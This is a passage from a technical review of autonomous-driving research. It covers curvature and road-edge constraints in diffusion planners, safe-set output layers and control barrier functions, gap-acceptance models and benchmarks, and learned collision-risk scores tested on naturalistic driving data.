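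Off-road penalties have the same difficulty. A test of whether a point is on the road returns yes or no, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the edge, where it is undefined. The usual remedy is to use the signed distance to the road's edge, positive on the road and negative off it. The size of this distance shows how far off the road the car is, and its gradient shows which way to move the car.

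### A worked case: FeaXDrive

*FeaXDrive* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses both a curvature penalty and signed distances in a diffusion planner, which turns random noise into a path in several steps. The team had good reason to address road edges. In scenes where two earlier diffusion planners scored zero, they found that leaving the drivable area was a factor in 69% of one planner's failures and 57% of the other's. Collisions that the planner caused were a factor in 32% and 45%.

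The first change makes the network predict the finished path at each step, instead of the noise to remove. Curvature and distance to the road edge are properties of a path, so training can penalise them directly.

The curvature penalty is the average over the path of

max(0, |curvature| − limit)²

where the limit is either 0.166 per metre or 6 / v², whichever is smaller. The first value is the turning circle of the car that recorded the data, with a radius of about 6 m. The second limits sideways acceleration to 6 m/s² and takes over above about 6 m/s. At 20 m/s the tightest permitted radius is 67 m. This is the speed-dependent limit that the kinematic layers in the previous section lacked, although here it is only a soft constraint.

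Drivable-area guidance works while the planner is running and doesn't change the network's weights. At each step, the program places the car's rectangular outline along the path and uses a detailed map to look up the signed distance from each of its four corners to the road edge. If a corner is off the road or too close to the edge, the program shifts the path in the direction that reduces a smooth penalty. The guidance and the distance map took about 20 of the planner's 349 milliseconds per path.

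The last component is a feasibility reward for staying within the curvature limit. After learning from recorded driving, the planner generates several paths for the same scene, and reinforcement learning makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The standard version uses only the benchmark's score, to which Wang and colleagues add the feasibility reward.

The planner was tested on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths from 0 to 100 on collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress.

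| Version | Score | Paths leaving the road | Paths over the curvature limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts noise | 85.32 | 6.16% | 11.36% |
| Predicts the path | 86.56 | 5.42% | 7.51% |
| With curvature penalty | 86.57 | 5.06% | 0.13% |
| With penalty and road guidance | 88.75 | 2.54% | 0.88% |
| The same, then standard reinforcement learning | 90.56 | 1.72% | 5.79% |
| The same, then learning with feasibility reward | 90.00 | 1.69% | 2.40% |

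The curvature penalty removed nearly all the curvature violations without lowering the score. Most of the violations had involved slow vehicles, as in Cui and colleagues' experiment. Of the 912 violations before the penalty, 677 occurred below 2 m/s. The penalty also reduced violations at higher speeds, from 235 to 8.

Road guidance halved the share of paths leaving the road, but it raised curvature violations slightly, presumably because some corrections bend the path.

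Reinforcement learning on the benchmark score alone raised the score but multiplied curvature violations by more than six. An older planner, ReCogDrive, also scored higher after such training, while its violations rose from 8.05% to 15.5%. The benchmark evidently does little to discourage impossible turns, so a planner trained to maximise it can produce more of them. Adding the feasibility reward prevented over half of the increase but lowered the score by 0.56 points.

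The researchers trained and scored the planner with the same curvature limit, which favours it over planners trained without that limit. They report one result per version. The paper that introduced NAVSIM describes the test as non-reactive, meaning other road users don't respond to the planned path, although the researchers call it closed-loop. The method adds nothing about other vehicles. After learning from recorded driving, the planner avoided causing a collision in 98.1% of scenes, about the same as the two older diffusion planners (98.2% and 98.3%).

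### Mapping the output into a safe set

The alternative to a penalty is a hard constraint. *Constrained Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Environments* (Brosowsky, 2023), a doctoral thesis written with Porsche, develops ConstraintNet, a network whose last layer can produce only permitted outputs. One application is a controller that follows the vehicle ahead.

At each moment, the program calculates a lowest and a highest permitted acceleration. The network outputs two positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer returns

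acceleration = w₁ × lowest + w₂ × highest

Whatever the weights, the result lies between the two limits.

RSS sets the highest permitted acceleration, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², and braking of 7 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader. At or below the safe distance, the car must brake at 7 m/s². RSS alone would impose this braking abruptly, so Brosowsky extended the rule to longer gaps. At those gaps, the limit is the highest acceleration that still lets the car avoid a collision by braking progressively harder. The lowest permitted acceleration, −3.5 m/s² at 20 m/s, comes from a standard for adaptive cruise control.

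At the speeds in the running example, the safe distance under these assumptions is 29.3 m, and Brosowsky's formulas give the following limits.

| Gap | Highest permitted acceleration | What the network can choose |
|---|---|---|
| 29.3 m | −7 m/s² | Nothing; the car brakes at 7 m/s² |
| 30 m | −5.4 m/s² | Nothing; the car brakes at 5.4 m/s² |
| 35 m | −2.2 m/s² | −3.5 to −2.2 m/s² |
| 41.5 m | 0 m/s² | −3.5 to 0 m/s² |
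| 55.3 m | 3 m/s² | −3.5 to 3 m/s² |

At 41.5 m, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would give −0.7 m/s².

Brosowsky trained controllers by reinforcement learning in a simulator, rewarding them for comfort and for keeping a 2 s headway. The table shows averages over six training runs, each tested on 100 drives of up to five minutes.

| Controller | Drives ending in a crash | Average headway error |
|---|---|---|
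| No constraint | 7% | 1.29 s |
| Output clipped by the network's last layer | 0% | 0.82 s |
| Output clipped after the network | 0% | 0.52 s |
| ConstraintNet | 0% | 0.52 s |

The safe limits prevented the crashes regardless of how the controller enforced them. ConstraintNet's advantage was that it learned fastest and most steadily. Brosowsky suggests that this is because clipping inside the network has a zero gradient whenever the output is outside the limits. Removing comfort from the reward nearly eliminated the unconstrained controller's crashes.

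The zero crash rate confirms the theory under favourable conditions. The simulator gives the controller exact positions and speeds, and every drive and every cut-in by another car starts outside the safe distance. Real drivers often cut in closer. If a car cut in 13 m ahead, with both cars travelling at 20 m/s, the safe distance would be 18.4 m, so the controller would brake at 7 m/s². Keane and Gao describe how human drivers in that position let the gap grow gradually.

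### Barrier-function layers

A control barrier function limits how quickly a car may use up its safety margin. Let m be a margin that must never become negative, such as the gap minus the distance the follower covers in one second. The rule is

rate of change of m + p × m ≥ 0

where p is a positive number. The margin may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero.

In the running example, m is 30 − 20 = 10 m. It changes at −5 − acceleration, because the gap shrinks by 5 m/s and any acceleration increases the distance the follower covers in a second. The rule therefore requires

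acceleration ≤ 10p − 5

With p = 0.2, the car must brake at 3 m/s² or harder. With p = 0.5, it may hold its speed. With p = 1, it may accelerate at up to 5 m/s² for now but must brake harder later.

Designers traditionally fix p in advance, and cautious values keep the car further from obstacles than necessary. In *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021), a network sets p for each situation and computes a proposed action. The last layer then solves a small optimisation problem to find the best permitted action. The solution is differentiable, so training can adjust all the earlier layers.

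The guarantee holds for any positive p if the car starts with a non-negative margin, its equations of motion are known exactly, and its actions always satisfy the rule. Unlike RSS, the rule doesn't include a worst case for the leader unless the designer builds one into the margin. If the leader brakes sharply, the rule may require more braking than the car can deliver.

In *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network to steer around a parked car using only camera images. The barrier layer relies on the network's estimates of where both cars are, so safe steering depends on how accurate those estimates are.

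| Version | Crash rate | Smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier layer | 53% | 0.43 m |
| Barrier layer with estimated positions | 28% | 0.55 m |
| Barrier layer with true positions | 3% | 0.61 m |

The layer roughly halved the crash rate, but the car still crashed in 28% of runs, too often to be considered safe. Most of the remaining crashes came from errors in the estimated positions. Errors in the obstacle's sideways position did the most harm because the estimate can then place the obstacle on the wrong side of the car. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the last 3% came from inexact equations of motion and from applying the rule only at intervals.

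### When no safe action exists

A car can end up with no action that satisfies the safety rule, for example when another vehicle cuts in late or something suddenly appears from behind a parked van. ConstraintNet then drops the ordinary braking limit and brakes at the rate the RSS-based limit requires. This always produces a command, but braking at 7 m/s² may not prevent a crash, and the car may not be able to brake that hard on a wet road.

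A barrier layer's optimisation problem has no solution when the safety rule conflicts with the limits of the brakes or steering. Xiao and colleagues removed those limits during training and restored them afterwards. They acknowledge that unfamiliar inputs can still make the problem unsolvable, and propose a further constraint that keeps the car away from states where no solution exists. A designer would still need a fallback, such as full braking.

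When danger appears suddenly, Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) also requires the car to break a traffic rule if that avoids the crash without causing another, for example by swerving across a lane marking. A controller that only sets acceleration can't swerve.

### Why the same rule can mislead a predictor

People often drive closer than RSS allows. With the values used at the start of this section, RSS requires a gap of 40.4 m between two cars travelling at 20 m/s. A driver who followed the Intelligent Driver Model, with the parameters Mo and colleagues used, would settle at 35.7 m and so constantly break the rule. Laughter's count of drivers who relied on the leader not braking hard is further evidence of close following. UDV's *Distance-related behaviour on motorways*, a study for German insurers, began partly because accidents caused by short distances were increasing.

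A safe-distance rule is meant to make a planner keep a longer gap than people do, but a predictor has to account for tailgating. Even a soft penalty can distort its forecasts. In the earlier calculation, a penalty weight of 1 moved the follower from 30 to 40.7 m behind its leader, so if a real driver stays at 30 m, the forecast shows almost 11 m of road as free when it isn't.

Brosowsky's thesis reflects this difference by requiring its controller, but not its predictor of other vehicles, to keep a safe distance. The predictor is exempt because, as Brosowsky notes, drivers on motorways may cut in recklessly. It returns two possible paths for each neighbouring vehicle, one for cutting in and one for passing. Its constraints only keep the two paths apart sideways, so that they don't merge into an average that no driver would follow. In tests on recorded motorway driving, Brosowsky's networks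 recognised cut-ins much earlier than a simple physical model and had about half the sideways error of a constant-speed forecast. The version with hard constraints performed best overall.

Another option is to fit the rule to observed driving. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) cites earlier work that chose RSS distances using the highD motorway recordings. *SafeCast* (2025) builds RSS into a trajectory predictor and estimates acceleration and braking limits from each vehicle's recent movements, to make the rule less cautious and more realistic. This should reduce the conflict, but it also changes what the distance means, because a few seconds of gentle driving show how hard a driver chose to brake, not how hard the car could brake in an emergency.

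None of these studies trains one model with and without a safe-distance penalty and then scores it as both a planner and a predictor, so the size of the conflict is unknown. It should be smallest for penalties on outcomes that recorded drivers also avoid, such as two cars occupying the same space. Even then, a predictor should apply an overlap penalty only to paths that belong to the same possible future. If one car may turn and another may go straight, their predicted paths can cross without either prediction being wrong.

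## How can gap-acceptance knowledge improve predictions of who goes first?

Gap-acceptance research reduces forecasting to a yes-or-no question about two road users and identifies the few inputs that matter most. A simple regression on those inputs often predicts who goes first about as well as a large neural network. In one comparison, simulating the driver's decision also reduced errors in predicted positions. Neither approach reliably predicts when a driver will take a very short gap or turn down a very long one.

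### From a threshold to a curve

The critical gap is the shortest gap in main-road traffic that a driver waiting on a side road would accept. *Estimation of Critical Gap Based on Raff's Definition* describes it as the shortest time between main-road vehicles in which a typical side-road vehicle can make its manoeuvre. The oldest models give every driver the same critical gap. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (Mertens, Ruof and colleagues, 2024) gives this value as about 6 s for crossing from a stop sign and 4 s for merging.

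With a fixed threshold of 4 s, every driver rejects a gap of 3.9 s and accepts one of 4.1 s. Real drivers differ from each other, and one driver may choose differently on different days, so later models treat the critical gap as random. The probability that a driver accepts a gap is then the share of critical gaps shorter than it. If critical gaps follow a bell curve, this gives the formula known as Miller's model, which *Can Global Optimization Strategy Outperform Myopic Strategy for Bayesian Parameter Estimation?* (2020) applies to merging. A logistic curve has almost the same shape and is easier to extend:

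probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^(−k (gap − T)))

Here T is the critical gap, which half of drivers accept, and k sets how steep the curve is. The table uses k = 2 per second.

| Gap | Fixed threshold of 4 s | Curve with T = 4 s | Curve with T = 5 s, as for a slow lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | Reject | 12% | 2% |
| 4 s | Borderline | 50% | 12% |
| 5 s | Accept | 88% | 50% |

An automated car on the main road should prepare for a 12% chance that somebody pulls out in front of it. With the fixed threshold, the predicted chance would be zero.

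### What recorded choices reveal

Researchers can't observe a critical gap directly, so they have to estimate the distribution of critical gaps from many accepted and rejected gaps. If a driver rejects a 3 s gap and accepts one of 6 s, the critical gap lies between the two, provided it didn't change in the meantime. If a driver accepts the first gap, of 8 s, researchers learn only that the critical gap is below 8 s.

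Gap-acceptance models also have to assume how consistent each driver's critical gap is. *Generalized Gap Acceptance Models for Unsignalized Intersections* (Abhishek, Boon and Mandjes, 2018) distinguishes models in which drivers keep one critical gap from models in which they draw a new one at every attempt. Its model combines the two. Each type of vehicle has its own narrow range of critical gaps, longer for lorries than for motorcycles, and these gaps shrink with each failed attempt as the driver loses patience.

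The evidence on impatience is mixed. *Modeling Behavior of U-Turning Vehicles at the Median Opening* cites several studies in which critical gaps became shorter as drivers waited. Mansour Khaki and Mohammadnazar (2021), in *A probabilistic model for pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at uncontrolled midblock crosswalks*, found the opposite among 277 pedestrians filmed in Tehran. In their logistic model, each extra second of gap adds 2.021 to the exponent and each second already spent waiting subtracts 0.089. Ten seconds of waiting therefore lengthens the critical gap by 0.89 / 2.021 = 0.44 s. (The coefficients are more useful than the percentages in the text, which give a critical gap of 2.75 s but also a 60% chance of accepting 2 s.)

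Selection could produce this result even if waiting changed nobody's behaviour. Suppose half the people at a crossing are bold and accept any gap above 3 s, while the other half are cautious and need 6 s. If 60% of gaps are longer than 3 s and 20% are longer than 6 s, 40% of the bold group and 80% of the cautious group will still be waiting after the first gap. Half of the people who have just arrived would accept a 4.5 s gap, but only a third of those who have already let one gap pass would do so.

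Waiting time can still help predict who goes first, because a long wait is a sign of caution. But a planner shouldn't treat the waiting-time coefficient as the effect of making someone wait.

### How a decision builds up

The logistic curve gives the chance that a driver goes but not when, while evidence-accumulation models describe both. In these models, a driver adds up noisy impressions for and against going until the total reaches an upper boundary (go) or a lower one (stay).

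Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, tested such a model on left turns across oncoming traffic. Sixteen people made 1,878 turns in a driving simulator. Each time they stopped at the junction, an oncoming car appeared 90, 120 or 150 m away, with a time-to-arrival of 4, 5 or 6 s. In their model, during each short time step dt,

change in evidence = α × (time-to-arrival + β × distance − θ) × dt + noise

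and the boundaries are at

± b₀ / (1 + e^(−c (time-to-arrival − τ)))

so they move closer together as the car approaches and the driver needs less evidence to decide.

This example uses invented values of α = 1, β = 0.02 s/m and θ = 7 s. A car 120 m away and approaching at 24 m/s has a time-to-arrival of 5 s. The evidence at first favours going, because 5 + 0.02 × 120 − 7 = 0.4. As the time and distance shrink, the sum falls, and it turns negative after 0.27 s. A driver who hasn't committed by then starts drifting towards staying. With c = 1 per second and τ = 4 s, the boundaries narrow from 73% of their full width when the car is 5 s away to 27% when it is 3 s away.

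The drivers went more often when the car was further away in time or distance. They also took longer to start moving when they had more time, which the moving boundaries explain. Two simpler versions with fixed boundaries predicted the choices equally well but missed this effect on timing. The moving boundaries therefore seem to help more with predicting when drivers go than whether they go.

The researchers also fitted the model to eight of the nine combinations of time and distance and predicted the ninth. The predictions were still fairly good. They were worst for the car that was 150 m and 4 s away, which was travelling at 135 km/h through a simulated city.

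Models of other manoeuvres need different terms. Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2023) fitted eight versions of an evidence-accumulation model to 1,758 simulator decisions about overtaking in *A cognitive process approach to modeling gap acceptance in overtaking*. In the versions that fit the data best, the starting point of the evidence depends on the driver's own speed, so a fast driver begins closer to the decision to overtake.

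*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply accumulation models to traffic. In several comparisons, these models described response times better than a fixed delay or threshold did, but they don't consistently outperform other kinds of model, and results are mixed on whether shrinking boundaries help. In most of the publications, the model was never tested on data it hadn't been fitted to, which is a serious gap if the aim is prediction.

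### Adding the decision to a learned predictor

The simplest way to use this knowledge is to supply the gap, the time-to-arrival and the distance as input features. A designer can also build a separate module for the decision. Mertens and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether a vehicle that must yield will enter an intersection ahead of one with priority. It has four inputs: the speeds of both vehicles, the distance from the priority vehicle to its stop line, and the distance the yielding vehicle must still cover to be safely across or merged. The last input matters because a car already rolling needs a shorter gap than one standing still.

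A second network receives the decision and predicts the vehicle's acceleration. This split lets a traffic-control system replace the decision, for example by giving a connected car permission to go first, and then predict what other road users will do.

On single video frames from an intersection in Aachen, the decision network was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the rule in the SUMO simulator. When Mertens and colleagues ran the whole system forward, it predicted the correct crossing order for 83.6% of vehicle pairs. The second figure is the better guide to forecasting, because small errors in predicted speed can change who arrives first. But it has no baseline for comparison, so we can't tell how much the separate module helped. The validation data also cover only a tenth of one hour of traffic, from the same intersection as the training data.

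### A benchmark for who goes first

*Benchmarking Behavior Prediction Models in Gap Acceptance Scenarios* (Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov, 2022) presents a common test for models that predict gap acceptance. In each scenario, an automated car has priority, and a human driver may enter the conflict area before it (accepting the gap) or after it (rejecting the gap). The benchmark can test predictions made when the gap opens, when it reaches a fixed size, or at the last moment when the automated car could still brake safely.

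At that last moment, wrongly predicting that the human will go causes needless braking, while wrongly predicting that the human will wait may cause a crash. The benchmark therefore uses the true negative rate under perfect recall, which is the share of rejected gaps that raise no alarm when the alarm threshold is set just low enough to catch every accepted gap. If the lowest probability of acceptance that a model gives to any accepted gap is 8%, every prediction of 8% or more has to raise an alarm. If the model puts 60 of 100 rejected gaps below 8%, it scores 60%.

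The score suits the problem but can be unreliable, because a single accepted gap sets the threshold. The benchmark's roundabout data contain only 33 gaps that drivers accepted this late, so a test set with a fifth of the data has about seven.

The researchers compared two large trajectory predictors and four models that predict only the yes-or-no decision. On randomly chosen test cases, logistic regression had the highest AUROC of those four in all 16 comparisons. On lane changes, the best model overall was always one of the four. The researchers caution that their datasets were small, which favours simple models.

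A harder test used the most unusual behaviour, namely the smallest accepted gaps and the largest rejected ones. When predicting at the last useful moment, no model did substantially better than chance on these cases in both datasets.

### The Commotions comparison

A network trained on ordinary decisions may have learned little about unusual ones, and a theory of how people decide might make up for this. In *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (2023), Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues tested this idea with Commotions, a model that psychologists and engineers had developed to explain interactions on the road.

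At each time step, a simulated driver in Commotions estimates the other vehicle's position from noisy observations. It considers several accelerations, pairs each with either vehicle going first, and works out a safe plan for each combination. Plans lose value for hard braking or acceleration, delays and broken traffic rules. The driver gives more weight to plans that would also suit the other driver, because the other driver is more likely to cooperate with them. It adds up these values over time and changes its acceleration only when another option has become clearly better. Repeating the simulation many times gives a probability that the driver goes first and a range of times at which it might do so.

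The comparison used three datasets: left turns in a simulator (from Zgonnikov and colleagues), crossings at right angles in another simulator, and drone recordings of German roundabouts. For each dataset, the researchers trained and tested the models on ten random splits. An eleventh split reserved the most unusual 20% of cases for testing. The baselines were logistic regression and Trajectron++, a neural trajectory predictor.

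The table counts the comparisons in which Commotions was significantly better or worse. "Who goes first" combines AUROC at two prediction times with the true negative rate under perfect recall, which the researchers couldn't calculate for the right-angle crossings.

| Measure and competitor | Random splits | Unusual gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Position error, Trajectron++ | 3 better, 0 worse, of 3 | 0 better, 0 worse, of 3 |
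| Position error, logistic regression | 2 better, 0 worse, of 3 | 2 better, 0 worse, of 3 |
| Who goes first, Trajectron++ | 1 better, 2 worse, of 8 | 0 better, 2 worse, of 8 |
| Who goes first, logistic regression | 1 better, 2 worse, of 8 | 6 better, 0 worse, of 8 |

Commotions had the lowest position error. At the roundabouts, its average displacement error on the random splits was 1.08 m, against 1.33 m for logistic regression and 1.43 m for Trajectron++. But the trajectories for Commotions come from two copies of Trajectron++, one trained on accepted gaps and one on rejected gaps, and the benchmark uses Commotions' predicted decision and timing to choose among them. The lower error is therefore evidence for combining a cognitive model with a learned one. The researchers think the predicted timing may help filter out the least plausible trajectories, which fits the finding that evidence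 accumulation mainly improves timing.

On unusual gaps, Commotions clearly beat logistic regression at predicting who goes first, but it never beat Trajectron++ and lost to it twice. These results therefore provide no evidence that a model based on cognitive theory predicts more robustly than a good neural network.

Commotions uses only the current positions and speeds of two vehicles and assumes that both follow preset paths. The researchers gave its competitors similarly limited information, which probably handicapped Trajectron++ more, since it can normally use a longer history and the rest of the traffic. However, Trajectron++ received two-dimensional positions, which may have helped it, while Commotions received only distances along the paths. When the researchers gave logistic regression the two-dimensional positions, it improved in three of eight comparisons on the random splits outside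 the right-angle crossings.

The choice of version also favours Commotions, because the researchers tried 16 versions and used results from the same test sets to pick one for position error and another for the remaining scores. Both chosen versions assume that the vehicle with priority keeps its speed, which leaves out half of the interaction the model was designed to explain.

### What a test on unusual gaps measures

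Drivers are generally more likely to accept longer gaps, but a test made of the smallest accepted and largest rejected gaps reverses this pattern. If every accepted gap in the test is shorter than every rejected one, a model that uses only gap size and scores longer gaps as more likely to be accepted will rank every rejected gap above every accepted one, giving it an AUROC of 0.

Removing these cases from the training data also makes drivers look more consistent than they are. The remaining data has fewer accepted short gaps and fewer rejected long ones, so the model learns too steep a curve and becomes overconfident. The test can show whether a model uses other signs, such as a car that has already begun to roll, but the score is a poor guide to average performance on the road.

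Newer benchmark work has done more to add models than to test unusual gaps. *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark to other traffic situations and tested four recent trajectory predictors on a random subset of the roundabout data. The table shows the results after training on the rest of the roundabout data.

| Predictor | Displacement error, best of six | AUROC for who goes first | Calibration error |
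|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 1.36 m | 0.974 | 0.500 |
| AutoBot | 1.65 m | 0.986 | 0.421 |
| ADAPT | 1.74 m | 0.990 | 0.419 |
| FJMP | 2.02 m | 0.990 | 0.259 |

The model with the smallest displacement error was the worst at predicting who goes first, and the model with the largest tied for best. FJMP predicts all vehicles together, which the researchers suggest helps it with interactions. The differences in AUROC are small, though, and the researchers warn that results can vary a good deal between training runs.

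The calibration errors are more worrying. They measure the average difference between the predicted probabilities and how often drivers go. A model can rank gaps almost perfectly and still give probabilities that are off by an average of 0.26 to 0.50. Such probabilities would be useless to a planner that weighs the risk of a crash against the drawbacks of braking. Rescaling the probabilities on separate data could correct much of the error without changing the ranking.

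### Should acceptance always rise with the gap?

A longer gap should never make an average driver less likely to go, with everything else held fixed. Logistic regression with a positive weight on the gap already has this property, and a designer can impose it on a neural network with the methods described earlier. Time-to-arrival, distance and speed can't vary independently, so what is held fixed depends on the model's inputs.

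| Inputs describing the approaching car | Effect of more time | Effect of more distance | Effect of higher speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-arrival and distance | Go more often | Go more often | Not an input |
| Time-to-arrival and speed | Go more often | Not an input | Go more often |
| Distance and speed | Not an input | Go more often | Go less often |

At a fixed time-to-arrival, a faster car is further away, and people judge partly by distance, which explains the counterintuitive second row. Zgonnikov and colleagues found this pattern among drivers, and *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) shows generally the same pattern in both its human data and its simulated pedestrians. The Tehran study found no significant effect of vehicle speed. A constraint on speed would need a different sign depending on whether the other input is time-to-arrival or distance.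 Supplying time-to-arrival and distance instead, and constraining predicted gap acceptance to increase with both, avoids this problem.

The effect of waiting time should stay unconstrained, because drivers may accept shorter gaps as they grow impatient, but those still waiting also tend to be the more cautious ones. The network also needs the yielding vehicle's own position and speed. Without them, it can't distinguish a car already halfway across with 1 s to spare from one whose driver is choosing to accept a 1 s gap.

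Even a cognitive model can break the rule outside the range of its data. In the model by Zgonnikov and colleagues, the boundaries almost meet when the car is very close, so noise alone can trigger a decision to go. With the values from the earlier example, a full boundary width b₀ of 2, and fixed starting conditions, the chance of going is about 10% when the car is 4 s away but 26% when it is 1 s away. Those values are invented, and the experiment didn't include gaps that short. A designer should check for this problem before using such a model to predict decisions near a collision.

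The position of the curve can also depend on whether the car behind the gap is automated. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) found that drivers cutting in ahead of a Waymo automated car accepted a median gap of 7.58 m, compared with 9.57 m ahead of human drivers. The difference remained among cut-ins at similar speeds. Accepted gaps also depend on which gaps were available, so the difference may not come entirely from a greater willingness to accept short gaps. But a model trained only on interactions between human drivers could underestimate how often people will cut in front of the automated car using it.

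## Can traffic physics teach a model to score risk when crashes are rare?

A learned risk score can separate dangerous from ordinary driving better than time-to-collision (TTC), even when the model's training data contains few or no crashes. Physical rules seem to contribute less to this improvement than recordings of real close calls do. It is less clear whether learned scores also warn drivers earlier, because studies measure warning time differently and test mostly on near-crashes.

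### Few crashes and no risk labels

The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which fitted sensors to cars in the United States, recorded 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes (events in which somebody had to brake or steer rapidly to avoid a crash). Jiao and colleagues (2024) could reconstruct the vehicles' paths for only 11 of the crashes and 169 of the near-crashes. A larger successor, SHRP2, followed more than 3,300 vehicles and recorded 1,942 crashes and 6,953 near-crashes.

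Even a recorded crash doesn't come with a risk value for each moment. The last tenth of a second before impact is obviously dangerous, but the situation four seconds earlier may look normal. In *BADAS*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025) asked ten people trained in defensive driving to watch dashcam videos and mark when they would have acted. Across 726 events, the median time was 1.70 s before the collision, and 90% of the times fell between 0.70 and 3.47 s. Labelling the whole five seconds before each crash as dangerous would therefore include many moments when these people saw no reason to act.

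### Scoring unusually tight spacing

The generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM) avoids crash labels by learning what normal driving looks like. In *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict how much space two road users keep in a given context, which includes their speeds, their sizes and the direction of the space between them. Some versions add weather, lighting, road surface and the last 2.5 s of motion.

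The method assumes that spacing follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The network therefore only has to output the centre and width of that curve, and training adjusts them to make the recorded spacings as probable as possible. The score is

score = log₁₀( ln 0.5 / ln P )

where P is the probability that spacing in this context is larger than the spacing observed. The chance that the observed spacing is the tightest of n observations is Pⁿ. Setting this to 0.5 and solving for n gives the fraction in the formula. A score of 2 therefore means that the spacing has an even chance of being the tightest in 100 observations.

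Suppose drivers in the running example (20 m/s behind a leader at 15 m/s) keep a median spacing of 40 m, and that the logarithm of spacing has a standard deviation of 0.4. The median and standard deviation are invented.

| Spacing | Share of drivers who are closer | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 84% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 40 m | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 30 m | 24% | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 15 m | 0.7% | 97 | 2.0 |
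| 10 m | 0.03% | 2,600 | 3.4 |

In a fixed context, the formula imposes a hard monotonic constraint: the score rises whenever spacing shrinks, whatever the network's weights. It imposes no such constraint on closing speed, so a higher closing speed raises the score only if the network has learned that drivers leave more room when they are closing faster.

Jiao and colleagues trained one version on lane changes on German motorways. They compared it with two-dimensional TTC on 2,481 near-crashes and 110 crashes from SHRP2, and on 3,777 safe periods from the same recordings.

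| | GSSM | Two-dimensional TTC |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Share of alarms that are correct when catching at least 90% of events | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Median warning time | 2.60 s | 2.83 s |

The middle row means that GSSM raised false alarms in roughly 14% of safe periods and TTC in roughly 30%. The warning times are for the threshold at which each measure best balances missed events against false alarms. TTC warned slightly earlier at those thresholds, but GSSM warned earlier when the researchers compared the two at the same high accuracy.

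GSSM's advantage over TTC is mostly outside ordinary following. In 1,787 rear-end events, when each method caught at least 90% of events, 93.0% of alarms were correct for a version of GSSM with weather and motion history, compared with 90.6% for TTC. In crossing and turning events, no TTC threshold caught 80% of events, probably because TTC jumps to infinity at narrow misses.

The 2024 paper also found that the learned measure did not clearly outperform plain TTC when one vehicle was following another. It tested an earlier form of the measure on 66 near-crashes, of which 64 involved a vehicle directly ahead or behind. TTC with a threshold of 4.2 s detected 62 of them with no false alarms, while the learned measure detected 63 with three false alarms.

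The SHRP2 test has a weakness in how the researchers chose events. The recordings don't identify which nearby road user caused the danger, so the researchers counted the road user with the highest average risk under each measure as that measure's vote. They kept an event only if one road user received more than a third of the votes, with less than a third against. This left 2,591 of 4,875 events and only 110 of 282 crashes. The events hardest to assess with these measures were the most likely to be dropped, so all the measures probably look better than they would on the road. The votes also included several versions of GSSM, which may favour it over the four older measures.

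### Learning which of two moments is riskier

It is easier to judge which of two situations is more dangerous than to give either a numerical risk score. In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) train a network entirely on pairs of situations in which one is labeled more dangerous than the other. They take these pairs from three sources.

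| Source | Riskier state | Safer state |
|---|---|---|
| Time order | A later moment before a crash or near-crash | An earlier moment in the same event |
| Type of event | A moment from a dangerous event | A moment from normal driving |
| Physics | A recorded state with one variable made worse | The same state unchanged |

For the physics pairs, the researchers shorten the gap, raise the closing speed, reduce the sideways clearance or enlarge a vehicle. The network gives each state a risk score R, and training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, a standard formula for learning from comparisons:

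loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + e^−(R_riskier − R_safer)) )

In the running example, a physics pair might consist of the state with a 30 m gap and the same state with the gap shortened to 25 m. Suppose the network scores the 25 m state 0.7 and the 30 m state 1.2, which is the wrong order. The difference is −0.5 and the loss is 0.97, so training raises the 25 m score and lowers the 30 m score. When they reach 2.0 and 0.5, the loss falls to 0.20.

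This penalty never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart, whereas RACER's penalty disappears once the slope has the right sign. Li and colleagues give more weight to physics pairs with a larger change and to time pairs that are further apart. Two further loss terms pull scores near the moment of impact towards a fixed high value and penalise earlier scores that come too close to that value.

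The network receives the relative speed, its square and both vehicles' speeds, so changing the closing speed in a physics pair should change several inputs at once. The published procedure changes one variable at a time, with no mention of updating the others. If the others stay fixed, the network learns from states that can't occur.

Li and colleagues trained the network on 180 dangerous and 129 safe sequences from the 100-Car study, which covered about two million miles of driving. They tested it on held-out events from that study and then on SHRP2 crashes, which they had not used in training.

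| | Two-dimensional TTC | GSSM | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-Car: safe sequences without a false alarm | 80.1% | 82.8% | 97.1% |
| 100-Car: mean warning time | 3.29 s | 3.49 s | 4.32 s |
| SHRP2 crashes: safe sequences without a false alarm | 52.0% | 76.5% | 85.9% |
| SHRP2 crashes: mean warning time | 1.83 s | 2.63 s | 5.96 s |

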